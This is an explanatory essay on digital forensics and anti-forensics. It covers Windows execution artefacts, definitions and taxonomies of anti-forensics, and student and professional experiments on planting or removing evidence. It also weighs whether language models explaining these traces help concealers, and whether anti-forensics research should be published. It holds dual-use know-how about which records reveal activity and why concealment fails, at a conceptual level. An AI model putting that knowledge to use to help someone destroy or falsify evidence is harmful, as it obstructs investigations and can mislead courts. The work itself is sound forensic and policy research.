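# Language Models, Digital Forensics and Anti-Forensics: The Dual-Use Risk of Knowledge About Operating-System Traces

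## What are operating-system artefacts, and what is anti-forensics?

Digital forensics is the work of finding, preserving, analysing and reporting data from devices so that it can serve as evidence. Much of this data consists of artefacts, the traces that an operating system or a program leaves as it runs, such as a log entry for a sign-in or a record of when a program started. Police and prosecutors rely on artefacts in criminal cases, and companies rely on them in internal inquiries and in incident response, which means containing, investigating and recovering from a break-in to a computer system. Anti-forensics is any deliberate attempt to make evidence less available or less useful to an investigation.

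Knowledge about artefacts is dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes, because a person who knows what a computer records also knows what might give them away. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now explain artefacts to anyone who asks. How much this matters depends partly on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with the sources and tools they already have. It also depends on refusal, which is when a model declines to help, either openly or by giving only vague advice.

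### From device to report

The *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2006, divides an investigation into collection, examination, analysis and reporting.

During collection, the investigator decides what to acquire first by weighing each source's likely value, the effort needed to acquire it and how soon its data will vanish. The contents of a computer's memory disappear when the power goes off, so the investigator often copies them before the disk. The investigator then copies the disk bit for bit, using equipment that prevents writing to the original, and checks the copy with a hash. A hash is a short value computed from all the data, and changing a single bit produces a completely different one. NIST recommends hashing the original before copying, then the copy, then the original again, to show that copying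 altered nothing. If the matter may end in court or a disciplinary hearing, the investigator also keeps a chain of custody, which is a log of everyone who held the evidence, what they did with it and when.

Examination mostly means filtering out irrelevant data. A firewall's log for one day can hold millions of entries, of which perhaps five concern the event. Analysis then connects the remaining data. In NIST's example, a network log links an event to one machine, the machine's audit log links it to a user account, and another log on the machine shows what the user of that account did. The report must cover alternative explanations. If two are plausible, the analyst should try to prove or disprove each, and may have to write that the data support no conclusion.

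Lyle, Guttman and colleagues (2022) reviewed the scientific basis of digital forensics for NIST in *Digital Investigation Techniques* and judged that it rests on a firm foundation in computer science. They count at least 11,000 digital forensic laboratories in the United States. They also note practical limitations. An examiner may miss evidence, two examiners may find different parts of it, and a recovered file may contain material that was not in the original file.

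### What the traces record

Computers create artefacts during routine operation, and they store far more than they show their users. They keep some of this data for performance. Windows records what a program needs at start-up so that it can load the program faster next time, and most operating systems move data from memory to disk when memory runs short. Other records help with troubleshooting, such as the copy of memory that some systems save after a crash. Systems also log failed sign-ins for security and list recently opened documents for convenience.

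| Kind of artefact | What it records | Why the system keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Event logs | Start-ups and shutdowns, sign-ins that succeed or fail, changes to security policy, program failures; usually with a time, often with an account name | Troubleshooting and security |
| Configuration databases (on Windows, the registry) | Settings for the machine and for each user, including lists of recently used items | To restore the same set-up at the next start |
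| Records of program execution | That a program ran and, depending on the record, how often, when, and under which account | Faster loading, compatibility, convenience |
| File-system metadata | File names and the times of creation, last change and last access; on some systems also a running list of changes | To organise files and recover from errors |
| Browser and application history | Pages visited, documents opened, events inside the application | Convenience and troubleshooting |
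| Memory | Running programs, open files, network connections, current sign-ins | The computer cannot work without it |

Most of these records were not designed for use in court, which explains much of the difficulty in interpreting them. An event log holds only the events that the system's maker or an administrator chose to record. When someone copies a file to a new computer, the copy's creation time is the time of copying, but it keeps the original modification time, so the file can appear to have been modified before it was created. Memory changes with everything anyone does on a running machine, including an investigator's attempts to capture it.

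Timestamps deserve particular suspicion. *Signature Based Detection of User Events for Post-Mortem Forensic Analysis* (2013) repeats an old warning that a timestamp refers to "a clock with unknown adjustment". If the computer's clock was wrong, the times it recorded are wrong too. The same paper distinguishes between what an investigator can extract and what the investigator must infer. An investigator can extract a list of recently used items directly, but must use knowledge of the system and past cases to infer what the order of the items implies about the user's activity.

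The meaning of a record can also change between software versions. One counter of program launches started at five on Windows XP but starts at zero on Windows 7 and later. An examiner who forgot to subtract five from the XP count would overstate the user's launches by five.

### An example: was this program run on this computer, and by whom?

An employer might find a program for copying files in bulk on a shared office computer with several user accounts. Its presence does not show whether anyone used it, since people sometimes download programs and never open them. File-system metadata may show when the file arrived. For evidence that the program ran, an investigator turns to records of program execution. Windows keeps several of these, and they do not all count the same thing.

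One launch record covers the whole machine. It holds a program's run count and the time of its last run, regardless of who was signed in. Each user account also has its own launch record. In *Program Execution Analysis using UserAssist Key in Modern Windows* (2017), Singh and Singh found in experiments on six test machines running Windows 7, 8 and 10 that the per-user record contains a launch counter, the time of the last launch, and how long the program was in active use on the screen. Its count can differ from the machine-wide count because it covers only one account. If the machine-wide record shows nine runs of the copying program and one employee's record shows six, other accounts probably ran it the other three times.

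"Probably" is needed because the counters are not always accurate. When Singh and Singh launched a simple text editor with administrator rights, the count in one of its entries rose by three instead of one. Installing an application produced an entry with a run count of one and the installation time as its "last run". An investigator who took that entry at face value would report that the employee had used a program they had only installed. However, the entries remained after the applications were uninstalled, so a program's absence today does not rule out that somebody ran it last month.

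Other records add useful evidence but can also be misread. *Analysis of the AmCache* (Lagny, 2019), written at the French cybersecurity agency, studies the AmCache, a Windows database of metadata on program execution and installation. Lagny considers it extremely useful and widely neglected, but warns that special cases make it hard to interpret correctly. *Evidence Of Execution*, a documentation page for the forensic collection program Velociraptor, describes the database as tracking the first time a program ran on the system, even from an external drive. The same page covers a different record whose timestamp can be mistaken for the time a program ran. The timestamp shows when the program file was last modified, which can be before Windows was installed.

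The most direct answer would come from the security log, if the administrator had set the machine to log each new program as it starts. An entry there ties the program to an account and a time, and the log of sign-ins can confirm that the account was active then. (When ChatGPT was asked almost this question in *ChatGPT for Digital Forensic Investigation* (2023), it sensibly began with the security log, the machine-wide and per-user launch records and file-system metadata.) But a colleague may have used the account, either by knowing the password or by sitting down at an unlocked screen. To rule that out, the investigator needs evidence from outside the computer, such as a door log or a witness.

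Such a finding is persuasive when records that the system writes for different reasons agree. *Automated Inference of Past Action Instances in Digital Investigations* (2014) tested this on a small scale. Using two Windows XP computers, the researchers defined the set of traces that should all change whenever a user opens a particular web browser, and they logged new processes to check their results. When every trace in the set had changed together, they could date the browser's last launch, in one case to about 14:56 on 23 July 2011. One result did not fit because two instances of the browser had been running at once, which they worked out from the opening and closing times in the log. Two machines and two browsers are a small sample, but investigators use the same reasoning by hand.

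*Extending Detection Engineering to Digital Forensics* (2026) reconstructs a similar, more recent case. At 04:14 on 24 September 2025, a program ran from a folder open to ordinary users, two minutes after the last run of a utility that comes with Windows. These times come from execution records. The investigators also searched the file system's list of changes for program files in the same kinds of folder, which bears on how the program got there. Neither source could have covered both the program's arrival and its execution.

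### Defining anti-forensics

All of this assumes that nobody has tampered with the records. Lyle and colleagues warn that if somebody has changed data to mislead, the change may be difficult to detect, and that detection depends on the examiner's skill.

Practitioners had been writing about such interference for some years before 2006, when two definitions appeared that later authors still cite. Rogers's presentation *Anti-Forensics* defined anti-forensics as attempts to harm the existence, amount or quality of evidence from a crime scene, or to make its examination difficult or impossible. Harris (2006) criticised the lack of a general framework in the field and defined it more broadly, as any attempt to "compromise the availability or usefulness of evidence to the forensics process". This definition also covers a company's internal inquiry, because it doesn't require a crime scene. "Usefulness"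 is also the better word, because evidence can survive in full and still be worthless if nobody can trust it.

Ten years later, *Anti-forensics* (Conlan, Baggili and Breitinger, 2016) reviewed fourteen earlier definitions and concluded that most amount to any attempt to interfere with a scientifically sound investigation. This is the widest of the three definitions. *SoK* (Schneider, Ramming and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 123 publications on anti-forensics, adopts it but notes that the term is still used vaguely and inconsistently.

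There is more agreement about the categories. Rogers named four, and Conlan and colleagues built their longer scheme on them. *Hiding* keeps the investigator from finding or reading data that still exists. It includes encryption and steganography, which conceals one piece of data inside another. *Wiping* destroys data. *Obscuring trails* makes it harder to trace an activity to a person or place. *Attacks on forensic tools and processes* target the investigator's software and methods, and Conlan and colleagues add attacks on the investigators' own integrity, such as smear campaigns.

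Rogers's list has no separate category for falsifying evidence, and Conlan and colleagues classify fabricated data as a way of obscuring trails. Harris treats falsification as its own category, counterfeiting. This seems right, because a convincing false record can lead the inquiry to the wrong employee, while a wiped one leaves a gap and perhaps a suspicion. Harris also lists eliminating sources, which prevents traces from being created.

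### Why intent matters

Schneider and colleagues compare eight definitions of anti-forensics. Five refer to attempts or intentional activity, a sixth refers to a purpose, and the other two are based on effect alone.

Conlan and colleagues collected 308 tools that "can be considered anti-forensic in nature". Of these, 153 hide data, 113 wipe it, 38 obscure trails and 4 attack forensic tools. But 127 of the hiding tools are encryption software, and 33 of the 38 trail-obscuring tools are programs for sharing files directly between users' computers. Together these make up just over half the collection. Such tools have legitimate uses, and people encrypt laptops to protect their data in case of theft. A definition that includes all these tools therefore describes obstacles to forensic investigation rather than misconduct.

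Conlan and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that their definition also covers technologies that may not have been meant as anti-forensic, such as virtual private networks, which carry a user's traffic through an encrypted connection, and the encryption built into devices. Their leading example is the iPhone of one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The phone belonged to the attacker's employer, the county government. It encrypted its contents and could erase them after repeated wrong passcodes. The FBI went to court to make Apple help, then got in through a previously unknown flaw. A taxonomy meant to prepare investigators has good reason to include such protections, because a locked phone presents them with much the same problem whatever the reason it is locked. But the label does not work as a judgement on conduct, because the protections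 were built into the product and their presence is no evidence that the phone's user, let alone Apple, set out to defeat an investigation.

Schneider and colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that technologies are neutral and that data becomes evidence only within a legal framework, so a method counts as anti-forensic when someone uses it intentionally for that purpose. They take the point about intention from Sremack and Antonov, who in 2007 defined anti-forensics as activity that intentionally aims to deceive or impede forensic analysis.

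Routine deletion is not anti-forensics, even though it can deprive a later investigator of something important. Logs overwrite their oldest entries as new events come in, and programs usually delete their temporary files when they close. NIST's guide describes organisations that copy a departing employee's data in case they need it later, then clear that data from the computer. If an employee cleared the same computer after just hearing about an inquiry, that would be anti-forensics.

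The disk may look much the same in both cases. If the per-user launch record on the office computer holds no entry for the copying program, the employee may never have run it or may have removed the entry. To tell which, the investigator needs other records of the same event and some evidence of what the employee knew at the time.

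## Does knowing where traces lie help someone hide them as much as it helps someone find them?

One argument holds that this knowledge helps both sides equally because both can use the same information. An investigator who wants to find out whether somebody ran a program learns which records a computer keeps of the programs that run on it. Somebody who ran the program and wants to hide the fact can use the same information to decide which records to remove.

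Palmbach and Breitinger studied Windows records that can expose a false timestamp and concluded that none of them is reliable, because somebody can modify or delete each one. Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger (2024) cite this earlier work in *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction*.

But after reading the list, the concealer has to deal with every trace that would give them away, while the investigator may need only one that survives. Changing one record can also make it contradict another. If an employee on the shared office computer described earlier deleted their own launch record, the machine-wide record would still show nine runs, and the other accounts would explain only three of them. Missing records can also be evidence of deletion. For example, an empty browser history on a computer that somebody uses every day suggests that someone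 cleared it.

These replies show that concealment can fail. They don't show how often it does, and the evidence on that is thin.

### Experiments on falsifying evidence unnoticed

The best evidence comes from seven experiments by a group at the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg. *Controlled experiments in digital evidence tampering* (Freiling and Hösch, 2018) reports the first two, in which graduate students received a copy of a computer's disk and had to make it look as if someone had visited a website and downloaded pictures from it. In the first experiment they could use any tool and change any bit, while in the second they could change the disk only through a script they had written themselves. Each student then received another disk copy, either a classmate's forgery or an original in which the visit had really happened, and had to say which it was. Nobody mistook a forgery for an original,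 and detecting a forgery consistently took less effort than making one.

Schneider, Wolf and Freiling (2020), in *Tampering with digital evidence is hard*, used a copy of a computer's memory instead of a disk. In their scenario, a corrupt investigator plants evidence that a suspect's laptop had connected to a server selling drugs. Students needed an average of 927 minutes to make a forgery, compared with 532 in the disk experiment, and their classmates needed an average of 375 minutes to catch one. Two of the ten forgeries passed as originals. The students who made those two had no more experience with memory analysis than the rest, but they had spent more time on the task.

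Both experiments involved planting evidence. In *Prudent design principles for digital tampering experiments*, Schneider, Düsel and colleagues (2022) reversed the task. Students had to remove the signs of a website visit that had taken place, which is closer to the worry about hiding traces. For both the memory task and the removal task, the researchers also gave the forgeries to teams of professionals competing at a digital forensics conference.

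| Task | Analysts | Forgeries caught | Originals recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting a website visit on a disk, with any tool | Students | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Planting a website visit on a disk, by script only | Students | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Planting a network connection in memory | Students | 8 of 10 | 12 of 12 |
| Planting a network connection in memory | Professionals | 75 of 91 | 84 of 92 |
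| Removing a website visit from a disk, first run | Students | 20 of 31 | 12 of 12 |
| Removing a website visit from a disk, second run | Students | 19 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Removing a website visit from a disk | Professionals | 34 of 54 | 30 of 47 |

On these figures, analysts miss removed evidence more often than planted evidence. Schneider, Düsel and colleagues decline to draw that conclusion, and they have good reasons. In the first run, the students disagreed about what counted as a successful removal, and the researchers had to change the background story halfway through. In the second, chance decided whether a careless forgery went to a strong analyst or a careful one went to a classmate with little time. At the conferences some teams simply guessed. (For the memory contest, the table counts only the five teams out of fifteen that took part throughout, solved enough tasks and were clearly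 not guessing at most of them.)

Still, the removal rows are the relevant ones for hiding traces, and they do not support the claim that analysts nearly always notice. The professionals called 63% of the forgeries forged, but they also called 36% of the untouched disks forged, so they were only about 1.7 times as likely to give that verdict for a forgery as for an untouched disk.

Some differences between the laboratory and real cases helped the analysts, and others helped the forgers. The analysts knew that many of their copies were forgeries, while an examiner with an ordinary case seldom begins with that suspicion. The forgers worked on a copy of a machine that was not running, with no fear of interruption and usually with control over every bit. Few people who want to hide something have those advantages. The removal task also ruled out wiping the whole disk, so the experiments measure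 only how hard it is to conceal something without anyone noticing.

Schneider, Düsel and colleagues suggest that metadata, the data a system keeps about other data, is what makes forgery difficult. Changing a file's content may leave no contradiction, but changing timestamps or the references between records tends to require another change, which requires another. They think a perfect forgery may be impossible once metadata is involved. Of the two best teams at the 2021 contest, one thought nobody could make a perfect forgery, and the other thought it possible with enough effort.

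### Changing records on a running computer

Most people who want to hide something have to do it on the computer they are using. *Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering for Improved Digital Forensic Event Reconstruction* (2025) examines this case with ten master's students, who had two weeks to alter a running Windows system. In the scenario, a suspect receives an email explaining that a certain word is code for illegal material, then searches for the word and downloads pictures. The students had to make it seem that the suspect had downloaded the pictures before learning what the word meant. Such a change could affect a criminal case because it bears on what the suspect knew.

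On a running system, altering traces creates new traces. The study calls these second-order traces, and every student worried about them. Three tried to create as few as possible. Two ignored them, and one of these wrote that removing them would be "practically impossible and would continue indefinitely". The rest removed some of the new traces, then some of the traces left by that removal, and so on. The student who went furthest described a chain of issues in which each solution produced more problems. Checking the result on the same machine also left traces.

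Learning about Windows artefacts was easier than the work that followed. Four of the ten students initially knew little about them, but three of the four caught up with their better-informed classmates before starting, by reading, experimenting and asking AI systems questions. Most of the later difficulties did not come from a lack of knowledge. They included software that would not install, tools that did more than the student intended, and records that were no longer consistent with each other.

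Yet gaps in knowledge protected some records. One student left the event logs alone because they did not know where the relevant entries were or how to change them. Another saw no clear sign that the logs had recorded anything. Both considered deleting the whole log but decided this would look too suspicious. A better-informed person might have done more damage, so the study also gives some support to the symmetry argument. It does not settle the question, because nobody gave the altered machines to investigators to see what they would detect.

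Even a concealer with far greater resources can leave contradictions. Vanini and colleagues describe the dispute between the World Anti-Doping Agency and its Russian counterpart, in which examiners had to establish whether somebody had altered databases. The examiners recovered older copies and compared them with the current ones to find changed or deleted rows. They also compared times inside the databases with file-system times, which can expose backdating. However, such cases come to light only because the concealment failed, and nobody can count the ones in which it worked.

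### What survives on phones

The largest review of what remains after anti-forensics has the same selection problem. *Anti-Forensics Evolution, Platform Coverage, and Mobile Residual Evidence* (Okoye, Karim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 197 studies and looked closely at 18 that concerned phones. Those 18 reported 93 residual observations, which are separate pieces of data that could still be recovered after somebody had tried to hide, destroy or falsify evidence.

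Of the 93 observations, 48 (51.6%) were in app-private storage, which the system reserves for a single app. Another 27 (29.0%) were in operating-system storage, such as logs and file-system metadata. Of the rest, 13 were in backups and cloud storage, and 5 were in shared or external storage. An app may delete a message from the conversation on the screen while a copy stays in a file of recent database changes, and the operating system may keep records that the app cannot delete.

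Okoye, Karim and colleagues conclude that anti-forensics on phones moves evidence elsewhere rather than erasing it. They cite Ghost, an encrypted messaging platform that police dismantled in September 2024. Its modified phones offered self-destructing messages and remote wiping, but investigators still recovered critical evidence from the devices they seized.

The figures cannot support the general conclusion, though, because of how the reviewers chose the studies. They began with 27 phone studies that had tested an anti-forensic technique and dropped nine that had no measurable residual outcome. Every remaining study had found something, so the set could not have shown that a technique worked completely. The percentages are useful for deciding where to look on a phone, but they do not measure how often concealment fails. They also describe Android far better than the iPhone, which contributed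 only 9 of the 93 observations.

Some of the remnants were left by installing or running the concealment software. They can be valuable evidence that somebody tried to hide something, but they may not show what was hidden.

### A toy calculation

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much a concealer could gain from better knowledge of where traces lie. Suppose that an event leaves ten traces and that the concealer misses each with probability *p*, independently of the others. The concealer removes all ten with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰, so at least one survives with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. If the concealer misses each trace 10% of the time, at least one survives 65% of the time. If better knowledge cuts the miss rate to 3%, that figure falls to 26%.

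So the need to remove everything does protect the investigator, because even a concealer who gets each trace right nine times out of ten usually fails. But the protection weakens quickly as the concealer improves. It also depends on assumptions that real cases often break:

| Assumption | Concealer misses 10% | Concealer misses 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent traces, and one survivor is enough | 65% | 26% |
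| The investigator needs two survivors that agree | 26% | 3% |
| The investigator finds each survivor only half the time | 40% | 14% |
| Removing the ten traces creates ten more of the same kind | 88% | 46% |
| All ten traces survive or disappear together | 10% | 3% |

The second row matters because a single record is often weak evidence. To show that a particular employee ran a program, an investigator looks for records that agree, and the concealer can prevent that agreement without removing every record. The fourth row represents the trouble the students had on a running system, which offsets much of what the concealer gained from better knowledge.

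Traces can fail to be independent in several ways. A person who has never heard of a kind of record will miss every trace of that kind. Almost all the students in the timestamp study, for example, began without knowing any of the relevant sources in the Windows registry. A single act, such as destroying a disk, can also remove all the traces on it. In the extreme case, where all the traces are missed or removed together, ten help an investigator no more than one would.

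Records that a system fills from the same source also do not count as separate confirmations. The C-Scale, a scale investigators have for the strength of digital evidence, accounts for this by ranking evidence higher when independent sources agree, and higher still when those sources are hard to tamper with. Dependence between records can also hurt someone hiding traces, when removing one record makes another more revealing, as with the launch counts on the office computer.

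The model can also test whether shared knowledge helps both sides equally, by assuming that both learn from the same publication. Suppose the investigator at first finds half of the surviving traces and the concealer misses 10%. The investigator then succeeds 40% of the time. If, after reading the publication, the investigator finds every surviving trace and the concealer misses only 3%, the investigator's success rate falls to 26%, so the concealer has gained more. But if the investigator had at first found only one in five surviving traces, the success rate would have risen from 18% to 26%. Whether shared knowledge favours hiding or finding therefore depends on how much each side still had to learn. A trained examiner probably has less to learn about common artefacts than a first-time concealer does, but both may start with no knowledge of an obscure or newly introduced record.

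### When concealment does not have to be perfect

Unlike the concealers discussed so far, many would accept being noticed if the evidence were gone. Someone who destroys a disk will no longer seem innocent, but the investigator may never learn what was on it. For a person facing a serious charge, being suspected of destroying evidence may be the better outcome. Destroying the disk creates no contradictions between records, because no records remain on it. It also takes little knowledge of artefacts, so better explanations of them help less here than they do with careful falsification.

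Careful concealment can also succeed. The survey by Schneider, Ramming and colleagues includes work by Lowetz, Shepard and Coffman (2024), who tested techniques for hiding user activity on rented cloud computers. Using a set of 20 disk images, they found that the techniques can be highly effective when investigators have only a copy of the machine's disk.

A defendant may benefit from doubt about digital evidence without removing any traces. Schneider, Düsel and colleagues quote a textbook by Casey, who writes that doubt about the reliability of digital evidence does not necessarily make it inadmissible but does reduce the weight a court gives it. According to Casey, attorneys in several cases argued that evidence was untrustworthy merely because somebody could in theory have altered it. Making this argument requires only the general knowledge that tampering is possible. It can be hard to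 rebut, since even professionals in the removal experiment mistook many untouched disks for forgeries.

A prosecutor can reply to a claim of tampering that it would have taken many hours and a particular skill, and that nothing suggests the supposed culprit had either. Schneider, Wolf and Freiling describe this as the usual reasoning, and they measured the effort of forgery partly to support it better. Attempts at deletion also sometimes fail. In two American cases, *U.S. v. Tucker* and *State v. Mercer*, the courts had proof that the defendants had tried to delete browser data, in *Mercer* with special software.

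Investigators also have limited time, so a surviving trace may not help them. One of the two students who mistook a memory forgery for an original had spent 60 minutes on it, far less than average. In the memory contest, one team's answers became more random as the deadline approached. Real investigations also have deadlines and backlogs, so someone hiding traces may need to remove only those a hurried examiner would check.

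Knowing where traces lie helps investigators most by letting them go first to the records likely to bear on the question. But that knowledge goes out of date. Vanini and colleagues warn that well-known reference charts of how Windows updates its timestamps may no longer be correct and may not account for programs that behave differently. Experiments can correct any errors, but they take time.

### How defenders change the balance

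The operator of a computer system can make a list of traces much less useful to a concealer, most simply by keeping a copy of the records somewhere else. In the toy calculation, one complete copy of a relevant log that the concealer cannot reach raises the chance of a surviving trace to 100%, however much the concealer knows about the other nine traces.

Three students in the timestamp study acted on this reasoning. They decided against altering the mail program's records because the mail server might hold a true copy, and altered the browser's records instead. The remote copy discouraged tampering even though nobody had put it there as a safeguard.

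NIST's 2006 guide to forensic techniques advises organisations to turn on auditing on workstations, servers and network equipment, and to forward the records to secure central log servers. The guide gives anti-forensics as one of the reasons, since someone who breaks into one machine cannot change the central copy from there. It also recommends regular backups, which an examiner can compare with the current data, and rules on how long to keep records. Retention periods matter because if a server deletes a log after thirty days, investigators cannot use it for a theft that the company discovers after sixty.

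A central log server holds only what each machine sends, so an event that a machine was not set to record is missing from both places. The server also becomes a target, and an administrator who controls both it and the machine may be able to alter both copies. Organisations can reduce this last risk by having different people control the machines and the server.

A system can also restrict who can change its records. Vanini and colleagues propose rating each source on seven factors, including whether the user can see it, has permission to change it, and already has software on the machine that could do so. They applied the ratings to the records that Windows keeps when someone connects a USB device. On a computer whose user was also its administrator, most of these records were easy to reach. On a company computer where the user had no administrator rights, all the records they rated received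 the lowest level of concern for visibility, permission and editing software. The ratings are judgements on a three-point scale and cannot be added up, but they differ clearly between the two machines. That difference disappears if an intruder gains administrator rights.

Tamper-resistant logging is a further step. In one common design, each log entry includes a hash of the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. This makes changes detectable, though not impossible, provided that someone keeps a recent hash on another system for comparison. Schneider, Ramming and colleagues also describe a proposal by McDonald and colleagues (2017) to help selected files, such as logs, resist manipulation by building protection into the operating system, partly by encrypting some of its components.

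Such proposals are in the minority. Most research on counter-anti-forensics, the methods for detecting, resisting or recovering from anti-forensics, focuses on finding signs of tampering after it has happened. Schneider, Ramming and colleagues separate preventive measures from forensic readiness, which means preparing systems and staff to collect and preserve evidence before anyone needs it. A person can still delete a record, but readiness makes it more likely that another record exists and that someone secures it in time.

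Timing matters because the usual safeguards start late. An investigator's hash shows that nobody has changed the evidence since the investigator copied it, but not whether someone changed it in the hours or weeks before. A company can shorten that period by deciding in advance which logs to keep, who may copy a computer and whom to call. On the shared office computer, a log of new programs, sent straight to a central server, would have recorded the first run of the copying program before the employee had any reason to hide it.

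## Should research on anti-forensics be published?

Language models can explain operating-system artefacts because developers trained them on public text, including forensic manuals, research papers and practitioners' blogs. Some of that text describes how to defeat an investigation. The people who wrote it have defended publication since at least the mid-2000s, mostly by arguing that investigators cannot fix weaknesses they do not know about.

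### The case for publishing attacks

In *Counter-Forensics*, Böhme and Kirchner (2012) argue for openness in digital image forensics, where investigators try to identify the camera that took a picture or detect editing. They compare attacks on forensic methods to cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers, which has helped cryptographers build better ones. Keeping forensic methods secret, they argue, brings only temporary and uncertain advantages. A conviction in a public court also has to survive scrutiny by independent experts, who learn the method when they check it.

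The point about courts also applies to artefacts. An examiner who testifies that an employee ran a program six times has to explain which record holds the count and why the court should trust it. After that, the defence's expert knows about the record, and the employee probably does too.

Some early developers of anti-forensic tools released working software. Berinato (2007) interviewed two of them for *How Online Criminals Make Themselves Tough to Find, Near Impossible to Nab*. Vincent Liu regarded the work as whistle-blowing, because examiners were going to court without knowing how good their tools were. He also attacked the presumption in US courts that computer records are reliable. The other, a hacker known as the Grugq, said of releasing such tools, "If I didn't, someone else would", and hoped that publicity would push the forensics community to improve. By his account it did not respond,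 and when he presented his techniques to a police forensics unit in London, the only question came from an officer who asked why he was doing this.

The officer had a point, because the argument that publication leads to repairs fails if nobody makes them. Investigators told Berinato that they had seen a marked rise in anti-forensics over the previous year. Berinato attributes the rise mainly to tools becoming easy enough for non-technical users, and notes that many of the tools in circulation came from people who were not criminals. These are the impressions of a few consultants, vendors and tool authors, so they cannot show that the researchers' releases caused the rise, but they make it hard to believe that releasing the tools was harmless.

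*Anti-forensics: The Next Step in Digital Forensics Tool Testing* (Wundram, Freiling and Moch, 2013) classifies attacks on forensic software. One of them, a new and "surprisingly simple" attack on a commercial analysis program, could give an attacker a way into the investigator's own system. The paper also discusses possible countermeasures and argues that anyone testing forensic tools must account for malicious adversaries.

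### What a count of papers can establish

Academic work on anti-forensics was once rare. Conlan and colleagues cite a 2012 count in which only 2% of 500 digital forensics papers concerned it. The fullest account of research since then is a survey that Schneider and colleagues released in April 2026. They searched three academic databases up to July 2024 and found 12,853 papers. Screening titles and abstracts left 1,680, and closer reading left 123 that were mainly about anti-forensics or its countermeasures.

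| Among the 123 papers | Number |
|---|---|
| Studied countermeasures only | 57 |
| Studied anti-forensic techniques only | 36 |
| Studied both | 30 |
| Addressed forensic investigators | 109 |
| Aimed to protect people from surveillance | 7 |
| Aimed to help developers test forensic tools | 3 |
| Developed software | 45 |
| Made that software public | 15 |
| Explicitly discussed ethics | 4 |

Schneider and colleagues conclude that the research is "clearly" not producing large-scale methods that help criminals evade the police, and add that the share of papers on attacks alone has been slowly falling. They also see a drawback in the emphasis on defence. Offensive security research, in which people attack systems to harden them, is prominent in IT security, but anti-forensics research is not yet as prominent in digital forensics.

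The numbers do not support so firm a conclusion about criminals. Much of the relevant material was never in the three databases. Two of the early definitions that the survey quotes come from talks at security industry conferences, one by the Grugq and one by Liu and a colleague. Even excluding encryption and file-sharing programs, Conlan and colleagues collected far more tools than the 15 that the surveyed researchers released. The survey also excluded papers from before 2023 that nobody had cited, but a lack of citations is weak evidence about whether criminals had read them.

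The selection also favoured respectable purposes. Schneider and colleagues kept papers that set their work in a legal or investigative context, and they acknowledge that this excluded many potentially interesting ones. Unsurprisingly, 109 of the remaining papers were intended for investigators. In any case, people outside a paper's intended audience can also read it.

Even a complete count of techniques would not measure harm, because one easy and effective technique could do more damage than fifty that fail in practice. To find out whether criminals had benefited from published research, researchers would have to examine real cases, record which techniques investigators encountered, and trace where the offenders learned them.

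The count does support the narrower claim that academic researchers in this field work mostly on defence and seldom release tools. It also suggests that little of their work concerns records that show whether a program ran. Only ten of the papers dealt with operating-system internals such as the Windows registry and nine with application artefacts, compared with 30 on the content of file systems.

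The small number of papers that discussed ethics is harder to excuse. There were four: two dealt with privacy, one with laws that force people to hand over encryption keys, and one with the possibility of falsifying evidence. Schneider and colleagues say that silence on ethics does not make a paper unethical, but they think the community may rightly question whether a paper is constructive if it proposes a technique and discusses neither countermeasures nor ethics.

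### Information hazards

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The risk can come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or from a general idea that a capable person can work out in detail. It can also come from drawing attention to information that is already public, because someone who wants to do harm has many options to search through, and pointing out the most promising ones helps them.

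For artefacts, the exact structure of a launch record would be data, and the mere fact that Windows counts launches would be an idea. A review that ranked records by how often they decide cases would draw attention to the most important ones. It would help train examiners, and for the same reason it would help someone with little time to cover their tracks. The fact that information is already public is therefore an incomplete defence of publishing it.

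Suppression has risks too. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is worth pursuing, and that censorship can win a book more readers. But he only lists possible harms and does not try to weigh them against the benefits of openness.

Part of that weighing is whether publication helps attackers or defenders more, and *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that decide this. The paper followed a debate over OpenAI's decision in 2019 to delay the full release of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Researchers on both sides borrowed arguments from computer security, where people who find a software flaw usually tell the vendor first and the public later. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that those arguments carried over to AI.

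How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. It helps them most when they are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use a finding but not to discover it themselves. How much publication helps defenders depends on the same two factors, and also on how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

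Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a researcher should not discount the harm of publishing on the ground that another researcher will soon publish the same thing. Instead, the researcher should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. By this standard, the Grugq's remark that someone else would have released such tools does not count in favour of release, though his prediction that less scrupulous people would discover the techniques for themselves does, if it is true.

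The answer differs greatly between fields. Software vendors can often patch a flaw within weeks and send the patch out automatically, so disclosure tends to favour defenders. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in master-key systems, in which one key opens every door in a building. The researcher said there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of replacing the system, and locksmiths called the publication irresponsible.

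### Why nobody can simply patch an artefact

Skilled attackers would know much of this material without academic help. Rogers noted in a 2006 presentation that the "Underground" was already discussing his categories of anti-forensics. A year later, Dark Reading's *Tools Fight Forensics* quoted Paul Henry, who worked for a security vendor, as saying that most criminals make mistakes but that a smarter one could easily find tools. People in the Goldilocks zone are more like the employee on the shared office computer, who has a motive and some patience but no idea what Windows records. Even they could learn about well-documented artefacts from many sources, as most of the less experienced students in the timestamp experiment did, so another paper on those artefacts gives them little compared with the first thorough analysis of an obscure one.

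Published research also gives more to investigators, who could not easily have produced it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who pointed out that an army does not publish the location of its land mines because it has little to learn from outsiders. Knowledge of forensic artefacts is similarly worth more while the other side lacks it. But the United States alone has thousands of forensic laboratories, and none of them can test every record on every version of Windows, so they depend on each other's findings.

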